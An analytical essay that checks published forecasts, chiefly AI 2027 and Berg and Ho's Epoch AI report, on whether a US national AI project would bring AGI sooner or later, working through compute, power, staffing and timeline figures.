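Compute enters the estimate only as a fixed limit. To get the multiplier of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine that every researcher at OpenBrain works 30 times as fast. Each would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. They guess that this would cut progress per hour of thinking to about 22%, so research would speed up about 7-fold rather than 30-fold. More copies and better researchers raise the figure, and a lack of diversity among the copies lowers it somewhat.

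The model holds training compute constant throughout. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who replaced it with a newer model in December 2025, say they had no time to model growth in training or experiment compute. The earlier model has no input for OpenBrain's share of world compute, so a user can't compare a run at 20% with one at 50%. The four or five months from consolidation to superintelligence in the slowdown ending come from judgment rather than from the model.

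By coincidence, April 2028 is also the model's median date for superintelligence with neither a slowdown nor a consolidation. The model gives an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives between June 2027 and some time after 2100. In a range that wide, a few months gained or lost through state action would be hard to detect even if someone did model it.

Dean forecasts in more detail how many chips the world will produce and who will use them, and regards both forecasts as uncertain but informed. How the leading company divides its compute among uses is only a best guess. These projections include the private companies' growing shares and China's shift toward a single national effort, but not the American consolidation, so the jump from 20% to 50% is an assumption of the plot.

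Dean gives a reason the extra chips might help. As AI systems take over research work, they run short of compute for experiments. Dean projects that experiments will grow from 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while the share used to run the AI researchers rises only from 1% to 6%. Additional AI researchers would have too few chips to test their ideas. In the scenario's September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, multiply algorithmic progress by only about 50 for the same reason. Consolidation would relieve this shortage, but how much faster research would then go depends on the returns to compute, which the supplements don't measure.

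### Returns to compute in the story

AI 2027 compares the American and Chinese projects' compute and pace at two points. In August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and advances at about half its pace, a gap the scenario attributes mainly to the compute deficit. In February 2028, after the consolidation, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, but its progress multiplier is 200 to DeepCent's 150. If one treats both comparisons as measurements, the first implies that doubling compute doubles the pace, and the second implies that multiplying compute by five increases the pace by only a third.

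Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of the multiplier explains much of this conflict. They calculate every company's multiplier as if the company had OpenBrain's human staff and the compute that OpenBrain would have on its earlier trend. They do this so that the multiplier doesn't change when a company buys chips or dismisses people but its AI stays the same. DeepCent's multiplier of 150 in February 2028 is therefore how much its AI would speed up research with that staff and compute, and it doesn't account for DeepCent having far fewer chips.

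A multiplier is a relative speed, so two companies with equal multipliers can progress at very different rates if one has more compute or has already made the easier discoveries.

A rough check is possible using Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guess that a frontier laboratory with a tenth of its compute would keep about 40% of its research speed. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a laboratory with half its compute would keep about 76%, and one with a fifth would keep about 53%.

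| Date | DeepCent's compute relative to OpenBrain's | Relative pace from compute alone | DeepCent's multiplier relative to OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | One half | 76% | 40% (10 against 25) |
| February 2028 | One fifth | 53% | 75% (150 against 200) |

Under the strict definition, the actual pace should depend on both columns. Multiplying them puts DeepCent at about 30% of OpenBrain's pace in August 2027 and about 40% in February 2028. The August figure is lower than the half given in the story, so AI 2027 probably doesn't apply its definition strictly in the plot. Still, the two combined figures are much closer to each other than the raw comparison suggests.

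The quality of the AIs accounts for most of the difference between the two dates. In August 2027 DeepCent relies on an improved copy of the stolen Agent-2, while OpenBrain already has Agent-3. DeepCent's chips are also older and of mixed types, which makes them harder to use together. By February 2028 DeepCent has had several months to catch up while OpenBrain rebuilt its models for safety. OpenBrain has had its larger share of compute for only about three months. American sabotage is also slowing China by 40% then, and it isn't clear whether DeepCent's multiplier includes this. Because so much else changes, a forecaster can't use either date to isolate the effect of the extra chips.

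The 40% guess is weak evidence. It came from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this because they thought frontier research depended more on compute. In a larger informal poll on Twitter, 185 people said how much faster their research would go with ten times *more* compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the high end. This poll is closer to a consolidation, which adds chips rather than removing them.

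For OpenBrain's 2.5-fold increase, the Twitter answers would imply that research goes about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, and the 40% guess would imply about 1.4 times. At most, this would save roughly two months between the consolidation and superintelligence. All of these people were thinking of research done largely by humans. AIs that spend most of their research time waiting for experiments might gain more from extra chips, so the true speedup could be higher.

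### How late the authors expect governments to act

The late date of the American consolidation reflects a general expectation at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. According to its *About Us* page, major government intervention is unlikely before someone automates the work of a research engineer, and major governments will consider extreme moves only afterwards. The nonprofit has also run more than 30 rounds of a tabletop exercise in which participants play out the development of AGI, starting in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. In some rounds governments don't act even then, and the leading company takes over much of their power.

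If this expectation is right, a state would usually mobilize too late to bring forward the first milestone and would have little time to bring forward the others. In the scenario, however, China nationalizes AI research in mid-2026, nine months before anyone has a superhuman coder, so the expectation may apply mainly to the United States.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text, also doubts that AI companies will end up in full state ownership. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he expects pressure for government involvement once AI masters hacking, with the companies treated somewhat like uranium miners. He uses an example of wartime mobilization, the Willow Run factory, to estimate how quickly superintelligent AIs could convert the economy to automated production with state support. Ford built the factory at the government's request, and three years later it was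 producing a bomber an hour. The example doesn't show how quickly a state could bring about superintelligence, and Alexander is skeptical even of the scenario's pace of conversion.

AI 2027 is meant as a prediction and doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending, though it favors slowing down over racing. It promised separate policy recommendations that would look quite different. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and in August it published tentative proposals for domestic AI regulation, *How to pace the US frontier*.

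## Estimates of how much time a national project would gain

Neither *Situational Awareness* nor AI 2027 compares when AI would arrive under a national project with when it would arrive without one. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, comes closer. It calculates how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private companies' chips and if spending matched the peak of an earlier national program. It concludes that training compute would be about two years ahead of schedule, and that pooling alone would gain about one year.

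Both figures are input speedups. Berg and Ho assume the project has ample money and political support so they can study its physical limits. They neither predict nor recommend such a project.

### Why pooling could save time

Several rival companies split America's AI chips and train their own models, so even the largest training run uses only a small part of the national stock. A government that took control of the chips could combine them without waiting for factories to make more. It could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders for power equipment filled first. It could also do without the revenue that companies earn by renting out chips or serving customers.

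If capabilities depend mainly on compute, getting compute sooner should bring powerful AI sooner. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, attributes most past gains in AI capabilities to greater compute. It adds that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. The essay argues for tighter export controls, but the same reasoning would apply to a merged American project.

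### From a share of GDP to a training run

At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's share at the peak of the Apollo program was about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the Apollo figure and assume spending stays at that level for three years.

Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and write 2 × 10^29 of them as 2e29. An H100 provides about 2.2e10 FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. Berg and Ho assume that 80% of the budget goes to hardware and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. The total after three years is

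0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 = 1.7e22 FLOP per second,

or about 17 million H100e. They then run all these chips for 100 days at 40% utilization, meaning that the chips complete 40% of the operations they could in theory perform. Finally they double the result, because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. This gives 1.2e29 FLOP, and the arithmetic is correct.

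Their other method extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American companies and gives about 27 million H100e. Berg and Ho say that these chips could perform about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days, but the settings above give only 1.9e29, and reaching 3e29 would require about 64% utilization. Their headline figure of 2e29 therefore fits 27 million H100e better. 2e29 FLOP is about 500 times the compute used for Grok 3, the largest model at the time, from Elon Musk's xAI, and about 10,000 times that used for GPT-4.

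Converting these sizes into time requires a growth trend. An earlier Epoch AI report examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The table assumes that compute grows at that rate from July 2025, starting at Grok 3's 4e26 FLOP, and that the national project finishes its training run at the end of 2027.

| Basis of the calculation | Training run (FLOP) | Date on the fourfold trend | Time gained |
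|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's share of GDP | 6e28 | Early 2029 | 13 months |
| Apollo's share of GDP | 1.2e29 | August 2029 | 19 months |
| 27 million H100e, same settings | 1.9e29 | December 2029 | 23 months |
| 27 million H100e, Berg and Ho's higher figure | 3e29 | Spring 2030 | 27 months |

The claim of about two years therefore holds up reasonably well. Even large errors in the inputs change it by only months, because with fourfold annual growth, a factor of two shifts the estimate by half a year. One such factor is the doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, which is doubtful as a gain from state involvement because private companies can make the same switch.

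A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to begin in September, too early to use the chips that arrive in the last months of the year. Even if the three years of spending began in January 2025, the run would be about 12% smaller, a loss of about a month.

### Where the two years come from

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest run at the end of 2027 would use about 1.3e28 FLOP. The national project's run would be about 16 times as large. Pooling chips accounts for a factor of four or five of that increase, which equals 12 to 14 months of growth at that rate. Berg and Ho get this factor by comparing the pooled chips with those of the largest single project, assuming that both devote the same share of their chips to their largest run.

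Extra money doesn't seem to explain the remaining factor of three or four. Berg and Ho observe that an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year is roughly what American companies would spend on AI hardware anyway if Nvidia's sales kept to their trend.

Most of the remaining gain probably comes from concentrating the chips on one training run. Berg and Ho's calculation assumes that every chip works on a single run for 100 days. Dean projects that a leading company will put only 20% to 40% of its compute into training runs and use the rest to serve customers, generate data and test ideas. Raising that share to 100% would make the largest run 2.5 to 5 times as large.

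A government could order this more easily, because unlike a company it could go without customers for three months. But the order would also stop most research experiments, which would presumably slow algorithmic progress in the meantime. That makes the second year of the speedup less certain than the first, and public funding contributes little to it.

More recent data also give reason to question the first-year figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Merging the three would at most triple the compute of the largest, and only if all three had equal amounts. To reach a factor of four or five, the government would also have to take many of the chips at Google and Meta. Those two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google needs much of its share for cloud customers. Even in AI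 2027, consolidation achieves a factor of only 2.5.

The number of chips looks less doubtful. Epoch AI puts the world's deployed stock at 12 to 16 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.25-fold a year, as Dean projects, it will reach about 60 to 80 million by the end of 2027. An American total of 27 million would then be quite modest.

### Whether 7.4 gigawatts is enough

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. That is 274 watts per H100e. AI 2027's compute supplement assumes 700 watts for chips made in 2026 and 550 watts for those made in 2027. At those rates, 27 million H100e would need about 15 to 19 GW.

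The 40% utilization factor explains nearly all of this gap. Berg and Ho start with an eight-chip H100 server that draws 10,200 watts, add 10% for cooling and other overhead, assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and then multiply by 0.4 for utilization. Without the utilization factor, their total would be 18.5 GW, or about 685 watts per H100e, which is within AI 2027's range.

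The factor probably doesn't belong in this part of the calculation. A chip that completes 40% of its theoretical operations spends much of the remaining time moving data and waiting for other chips, but it generally draws far more than 40% of its rated power. A data center also needs enough power for its peak load. The higher range is therefore more realistic for a cluster of this size.

This weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not be a bottleneck for a while. The 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that they say companies plan to install in 2027 would cover 7.4 GW, but only about half of the higher requirement of 15 to 19 GW. Their alternative is to expand a large site already under construction. Expanding the planned data center at Abilene, Texas, to 7.4 GW would take roughly 2% of the state's generating capacity, and expanding the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, would take roughly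 6%. At 15 to 19 GW, the shares would be about 7% to 10% in Texas and 22% to 30% in Pennsylvania.

Construction time would be a greater obstacle than money. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 GW of gas generation at about $8 billion, so even 19 GW would cost little compared with the chips. But an earlier Epoch AI report found that plants of more than 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho expect government backing to shorten this considerably, citing Egypt's rapid construction of very large gas plants as a precedent.

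They also suggest that the Defense Production Act would let the government requisition electricity from nearby plants. The act's requisition power has lapsed, so the government would have to rely on its power to allocate electricity. A lawsuit over diverting a third of Pennsylvania's electricity could easily last longer than the months a national project would gain.

The project could avoid much of this by training across several sites, since the chips companies have already installed have power where they are. Berg and Ho analyze a single site because it is the hardest case for power. They point out that the one-year gain from consolidation does not depend on building power plants faster. The one-year figure is therefore the safer of the two estimates if power is scarce.

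### From early compute to early AI

Berg and Ho's subtitle refers to faster "compute scaling", but in their discussion they write that a national project could substantially accelerate "AI progress". Their calculation supports only the claim about compute, which is one input to AI progress. They don't name an AI milestone or estimate how much sooner it would arrive.

A compute advantage can be roughly converted into time using Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, about half an order of magnitude a year. Adding fourfold annual growth in training compute brings the total to about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a 16-fold compute advantage, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, equals about 13 months of overall progress, and the fourfold or fivefold advantage from consolidation equals about seven months. This assumes that a milestone depends only on the effective compute of the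 largest training run and that algorithms keep improving at their ordinary pace. The estimates could be too low if pooled chips also sped up research, or too high if the giant run left less compute for experiments.

The time saved also depends on how distant the milestone is. To reach 2e29 FLOP in two and a half years, the project would have to increase training compute about 12-fold a year instead of fourfold. Scaling would then be about 1.8 times as fast, so four and a half years of ordinary growth would take two and a half. A milestone that was one year of ordinary growth away in July 2025 would have come only about five months early if the project had expanded smoothly from its first day. A real project would probably have saved less, because new data centers take time to open.

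The estimated gain depends at least as much on the private baseline. In Dean's projection, a private company finishes a training run of 2e28 FLOP, which he treats as equivalent to 4e28 with 8-bit numbers, in March 2027. If runs then grew 3.4-fold a year, in line with the leading company's compute, they would reach 2e29 in mid-2028. Against this baseline, Berg and Ho's project would gain only about half a year. The comparison is imperfect because Dean's run lasts nearly a year and includes the additional training that turns a basic model into a useful agent. He also forecast 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, somewhat above Epoch AI's later estimate of 12 to 16 million.

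Consolidation saves more time if private growth slows. If compute doubles each year, a fourfold increase saves two years instead of one. This is a good argument for pooling if progress stalls for lack of chips, although it doesn't show that a government could buy more of them.

Berg and Ho mention several other reasons for caution but don't subtract any time for them. A government might launch the project because of a war over Taiwan, which could cut off its chip supply, although a war could also make officials push harder. Large purchases would raise chip prices, an effect the calculation ignores. A laboratory also can't safely jump to a run hundreds of times larger than any before it without first doing a series of smaller preparatory runs. Berg and Ho think this is perhaps part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more human effort than expected.

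### Other published figures

Most other work on national or merged AI projects doesn't estimate the time they would save. The research organization Forethought comes closest in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It thinks combining Western compute would speed up American development, but gives no figure. It is unsure whether the gain would outweigh added bureaucracy, less innovation and Chinese attempts to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. China might also centralize in response, and the American lead could then stay the same or shrink while both countries moved faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats acceleration as part of what a US National Project would do, and uses the Manhattan Project and Apollo as analogies.

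In an exercise by the think tank RAND, described in Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential*, participants playing American officials learn that China has decided on a $200 billion program meant to achieve AGI within 12 months. Part of their task is to judge whether that schedule is credible. The scenario doesn't say when China would have reached AGI without the program, so no speedup can be calculated from it. At Berg and Ho's prices, the budget would buy about 3.5 million H100s if China could get them, roughly doubling the stock China has in mid-2026 in the AI 2027 scenario.

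Other figures given in months measure a lead over rivals. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, wrote eight scenarios for RAND and tested them in 26 interviews. In "The New '90s", the US government directly controls AI development and foreign rivals are more than a year behind. They suggest that export controls, better security against theft and the rivals' failure to find other technical approaches could explain the gap. All three slow the rivals, and the scenario includes no estimate of the time gained by centralizing.

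Anthropic likewise thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, up from at least several months in 2026. This lead would come from tighter chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic's scenario involves no national or merged project, and its 24-month figure is unrelated to Berg and Ho's two years.

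*Europe 2031*, a European scenario, doesn't estimate the time gained either, but it describes a limit on what state purchases can achieve. If Europe adopted an ambitious policy in 2026, it could triple its share of the world's AI compute to 15% by 2031. The world total would probably stay the same, because chipmakers already produce at close to full capacity, and about nine percentage points of Europe's gain would come from the American share. Data centers might open sooner if European sites could connect to power faster, but the scenario treats both the size and the direction of this effect as uncertain. An American project that tried to buy more chips than private companies are already on track to buy would face the same limit on supply.

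Forecasters have paid more attention to whether a national project will happen than to how much it would speed up AI development. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts imagined that the first AI able to make AI research ten times as fast appears in the United States by 2035. On average they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop transformative AI, but neither group was asked how much sooner the AI would arrive.

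The workshop's participants also considered what form a project might take. They gave only a 14% chance to a consortium of several laboratories, the form closest to the one Berg and Ho analyze, and 9% to a contract with a single company, which would not by itself pool rivals' chips. Four of the eleven participants thought such an AI might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had put a plan into effect. Berg and Ho's project would need two and a half years to produce its two-year gain.

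## The view that government involvement delays AGI

Government involvement could also delay AGI, and some forecasters give it as one reason for their late dates. The case for a delay is strongest if the government steps in late in AGI development, as both *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 expect of the United States. By then there is little work left to speed up, but vetting staff, merging teams and dealing with lawsuits would probably take as long as they would have earlier.

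A takeover saves time only if it wastes fewer months than the faster pace saves. If R months of work remain and research goes m times as fast, the faster pace saves R − R/m months. For the American consolidation in AI 2027, the more generous of the informal guesses implies that m is about 1.4. The government could then waste almost seven months and break even if 24 months of work remained, but less than two if six months remained.

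Research is also easier to delay than to speed up. A faster project needs money, chips, power and willing researchers at the same time, while a single court order or missing permit can stop a data center. These arguments apply mainly to heavy or late intervention. A government that only issues permits faster does not disrupt research, and one that merges laboratories years in advance has time to make up the lost time.

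### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, forecast when AI 2027's superhuman coder would arrive, and Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published its dates beside their own in *Timelines Forecast*. Each forecaster first took a date from a model and then adjusted it for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy.

| Forecaster | Median from the model | Median after adjustment |
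|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 |

The model assumes that neither governments nor the companies themselves slow development, so FutureSearch's 2032 date includes no government delay. Any such delay has to be in the adjustment for factors outside the model. Lifland and Jurkovic also moved their dates a year or two later in making this adjustment, so FutureSearch was not unusually pessimistic about those factors.

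FutureSearch differed from the others mostly over technology. According to Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, it expected AI to need 14 months longer than they did to learn to work without ready feedback, such as automatic tests of its code. It added 8 months for handling large codebases, 7 for becoming fast and cheap enough, and 10 for unforeseen problems, such as poor communication between AI agents. These add up to roughly 39 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The total is approximate because medians can't be summed exactly.

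Schwarz puts the adjustment for outside factors at about one year, for three main reasons: governments might intervene more or a geopolitical crisis, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, might break out; the leading companies might stumble; or they might not make superhuman coders their top priority. He doesn't divide the year among these reasons, but an equal split would attribute about four months to governments and geopolitics together. The unrounded medians, January 2032 and November 2033, are 22 months apart, which would raise that share to about seven months.

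A claim that governments would delay AGI, like a claim that they would speed it up, needs an estimate of the effect's size, a mechanism and a comparison with the date expected without their involvement. FutureSearch has the comparison, because its model gives a date without any government slowdown. But it estimates only the combined effect of all outside factors, and Schwarz doesn't explain what governments would do or how this would slow research. FutureSearch therefore mostly asserts its claim about governments without supporting it.

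In April 2026 FutureSearch moved its median from 2032 to 2031. Its *AI 2027 Update* attributes the change to how closely events had followed the scenario, including the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. FutureSearch still regards research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction as real, but asks "will they really slow down development that much?" The 2032 median excluded government slowdowns, so the revision doesn't show how far FutureSearch has lowered its estimate of them.

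Mythos is weak evidence that friction with the government does little harm. Anthropic announced the model in April, soon after the Pentagon had tried to exclude the company from federal contracts, but had been using it internally since February 24. The dispute came too late to affect the model's development much.

FutureSearch's dates now look late for technical reasons. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. This is stronger evidence against the 39 months than against the adjustment for governments, since forecasters who misjudge technology can still be right about politics.

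### Dates that leave politics out

The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts several times since publishing AI 2027. It now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives three forecasters' median forecasts.

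| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | | A new model with less help from AI in early research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | New methods based on coding speedups and revenue |

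The new model in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) moved the forecast dates three to five years later. The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI could do was doubling, from every 5.5 months to every 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

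In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the speedup factor minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. Growing from 1 to 19 at that rate would take about 21 months, until May 2028. Methods based on revenue and task length gave similar dates.

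These forecasters also compare the actual pace of AI progress with the pace in AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised this to 75%. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the shortfall has an explanation other than government delay. According to the AI Futures Project, AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed, so actual progress started from further behind.

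In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The evaluation organization METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds of one before 2029.

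The main reasons for all these revisions are technical and don't involve governments, partly because the forecasters chose to exclude political delay. In August they admitted that they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for it. Their published explanations implied that the dates did, but some forecasters had been assuming the opposite. They decided that from then on their dates would be conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

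A reader can therefore accept a median of 2027 and still expect AGI several years later because of politics. The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" excludes government delays but doesn't add a speedup from state involvement. The example they give is that no government slows AI down, and their compute figures follow existing trends. Read literally, though, the phrase might also include a crash program.

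METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model. The drivers described in the published explanations are the supply of compute and human labor, the automation of coding, and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). None of these is a boost from a state. A user could imitate one by entering more compute, but would have to decide how much a government would add. In August the forecasters began simulating the leading company's training run explicitly, and they mention that this lets them predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI. The model can therefore represent a government that slows AI down, and the same input could presumably represent one that speeds it up.

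### How a government could cost time

Slow procurement is the most familiar way government involvement could delay AGI. In AI 2027, it delays the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's AI but not OpenBrain's research. Procurement can delay AGI itself only if the government buys the chips and data centers the research depends on. A national project would therefore be more exposed to procurement delays than a private company with a defense contract.

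Talent could be a more direct problem. In AI 2027's May 2027, officials sideline or dismiss some foreigners, people they consider politically suspect, and "AI safety sympathizers". METR's simpler model offers a way to estimate the damage. It makes the rate of software research proportional to

(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is human labor, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The ranges METR uses put α, the exponent on labor, between about 0.1 and 0.35. If a project lost a fifth of its researchers and nothing else changed, its software research would slow by only 2% to 8%.

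This estimate is probably too low for a real purge. METR's values are educated guesses, and the model doesn't account separately for research taste, so it treats every departing researcher as average. The people who choose a laboratory's research directions would be much harder to replace, and they are well placed to resign if they dislike working for the government. Still, the estimate suggests that ordinary staff losses late in the process would cause a delay of weeks rather than years.

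Mergers could also weaken the incentive to hurry. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, while people working on a project with guaranteed funding and no domestic rival might feel less pressure to finish it. Forethought also mentions that mergers could reduce innovation, because fewer groups would try different ideas. If each of five companies independently had a 20% chance of finding an important algorithm in a given quarter, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them found it. A merged laboratory pursuing a single approach would need to be more than three times as likely to succeed as any one company to match this. It could keep several competing teams, but its managers would then have to divide the chips among them, and might well favor their own ideas.

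FutureSearch's list also includes commercial distractions, which it expects to delay superhuman coders. That delay might be smaller in a state project, which would not have to serve customers. It is unclear whether losing competition would add more time than losing customers would save, and nobody on either side has quantified the tradeoff.

Political backlash has so far been harder to predict than technical progress. The AI Futures Project calls its forecast of AI's public salience its biggest error, since the survey it used as a measure showed no increase. Its forecasters suspect the measure was poor, because AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. To delay AGI directly, a backlash would also have to restrict AI development. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a long gap between AGI and its spread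 through the economy, though he notes that regulators have delayed even the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years. Such rules restrict what companies may sell, so they would slow AGI indirectly at most, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

Scenarios may nevertheless understate political delays, because a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave out unlikely events. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland imagines an extreme event with a 3% chance of happening each month. That writer would never include it, although the chance that it happens at least once in 24 months is 52%. An invasion of Taiwan or a sudden ban on large training runs could be events like this. But an emergency program that speeds up research could be one too, so leaving out such events doesn't clearly bias scenarios toward faster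 or slower progress.

### A single project without domestic rivals

A single national project might also go slower on purpose, as Aschenbrenner wants. A company that is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor can't pause for three months without losing its lead. If the government merged the two, only foreign rivals would limit how long the project could wait. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If the gap were still that large when a merged project paused, the project could spend up to seven months on safety before China caught up.

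The American lead over China may not last until the project needs it. In AI 2027, China is only two months behind by August 2027, and merging the American companies then would have gained little extra time. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model.

Lifland also describes a failed attempt to write a longer pause into AI 2027. He and his co-authors wanted an ending that turned out well even if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. They tried for a while, but every version seemed unrealistic because it required geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to make. This is evidence of what a few well-informed people could imagine in 2025 and hardly proves that a longer pause is impossible, but it does show that merging the American companies didn't solve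 the problem for them.

Even without a merger, a rule that bound every American company equally would let the leader slow down without being overtaken at home. The July 2026 essay that Axios reported on describes a larger version of this approach, in which multiple companies in several countries would be "scaling slowly and safely" instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants them to be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

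Finally, a project with time to spare might not slow down. Officials who had promised Congress a victory over China could treat a seven-month lead as a reason to press on. Without domestic rivals, a single project could go slower, but those who predict a delay still have to explain why its leaders would choose to.

### Taking control in order to restrain

A government might take over AI development because it fears the technology. Hastings-Woodhouse, whose paper takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable, proposes rules that would slow a government project. At fixed checkpoints, developers would have to make a positive case that the next stage is safe. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to block the training of a new model, and both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. The project's leaders would also keep the option of no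 longer trying to build AGI quickly.

She doesn't estimate the resulting delay, which would depend on how often the checkpoints came. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to repeat its safety tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. At that interval, a project whose effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner assumes, would have between one and two checkpoints a year. If all work stopped for a month at each one, a year of research would take nearly 14 months. During an intelligence explosion in which effective compute grew 100,000-fold a year, there would be about eight checkpoints, and a year of research would take about 20 months. Checkpoints tied to capability therefore cause the most delay when progress is fastest, which is presumably when their designers would want the delay.

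Restricting compute would probably slow research more than checkpoints at the ordinary pace. In METR's formula, the exponent on compute is between about 0.5 and 0.9, so if a government halved the available compute, software research would fall to between 54% and 70% of its previous pace, and 12 months of work would take 17 to 22 months. METR's note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

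Several of the people who wrote AI 2027 now favor such a slowdown. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for AI companies to pause or substantially slow development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The July essay's plan would stretch one year of development to perhaps a decade, a delay of about nine years. That is far longer than any speedup in the forecasts of national projects, and the essay argues fully for its claim of delay, which FutureSearch does not.

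The essay recommends such an agreement but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. A forecaster who wants to allow for one has to estimate how likely it is. At a 10% chance, a nine-year delay makes the average arrival date about 11 months later but hardly changes the median, which is what FutureSearch and the AI Futures Project publish.

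## Whether the state adds money and chips beyond private investment

State budgets differ widely across the forecasts. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. Berg and Ho give their national project $244 billion a year, which matches NASA's share of GDP at the peak of Apollo. The governments in AI 2027 mostly reassign chips that companies have already bought. None of this brings AGI closer unless the state pays for something that companies would have bought later or not at all.

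### Private spending and the Apollo yardstick

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of data center economics, estimated in June that the largest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion in 2026, or 2% of US GDP. That estimate is already too low, because guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone totaled $720 billion to $740 billion in late October, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is about 2.2% of GDP and, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate Berg and Ho's annual budget would last about three and a half months.

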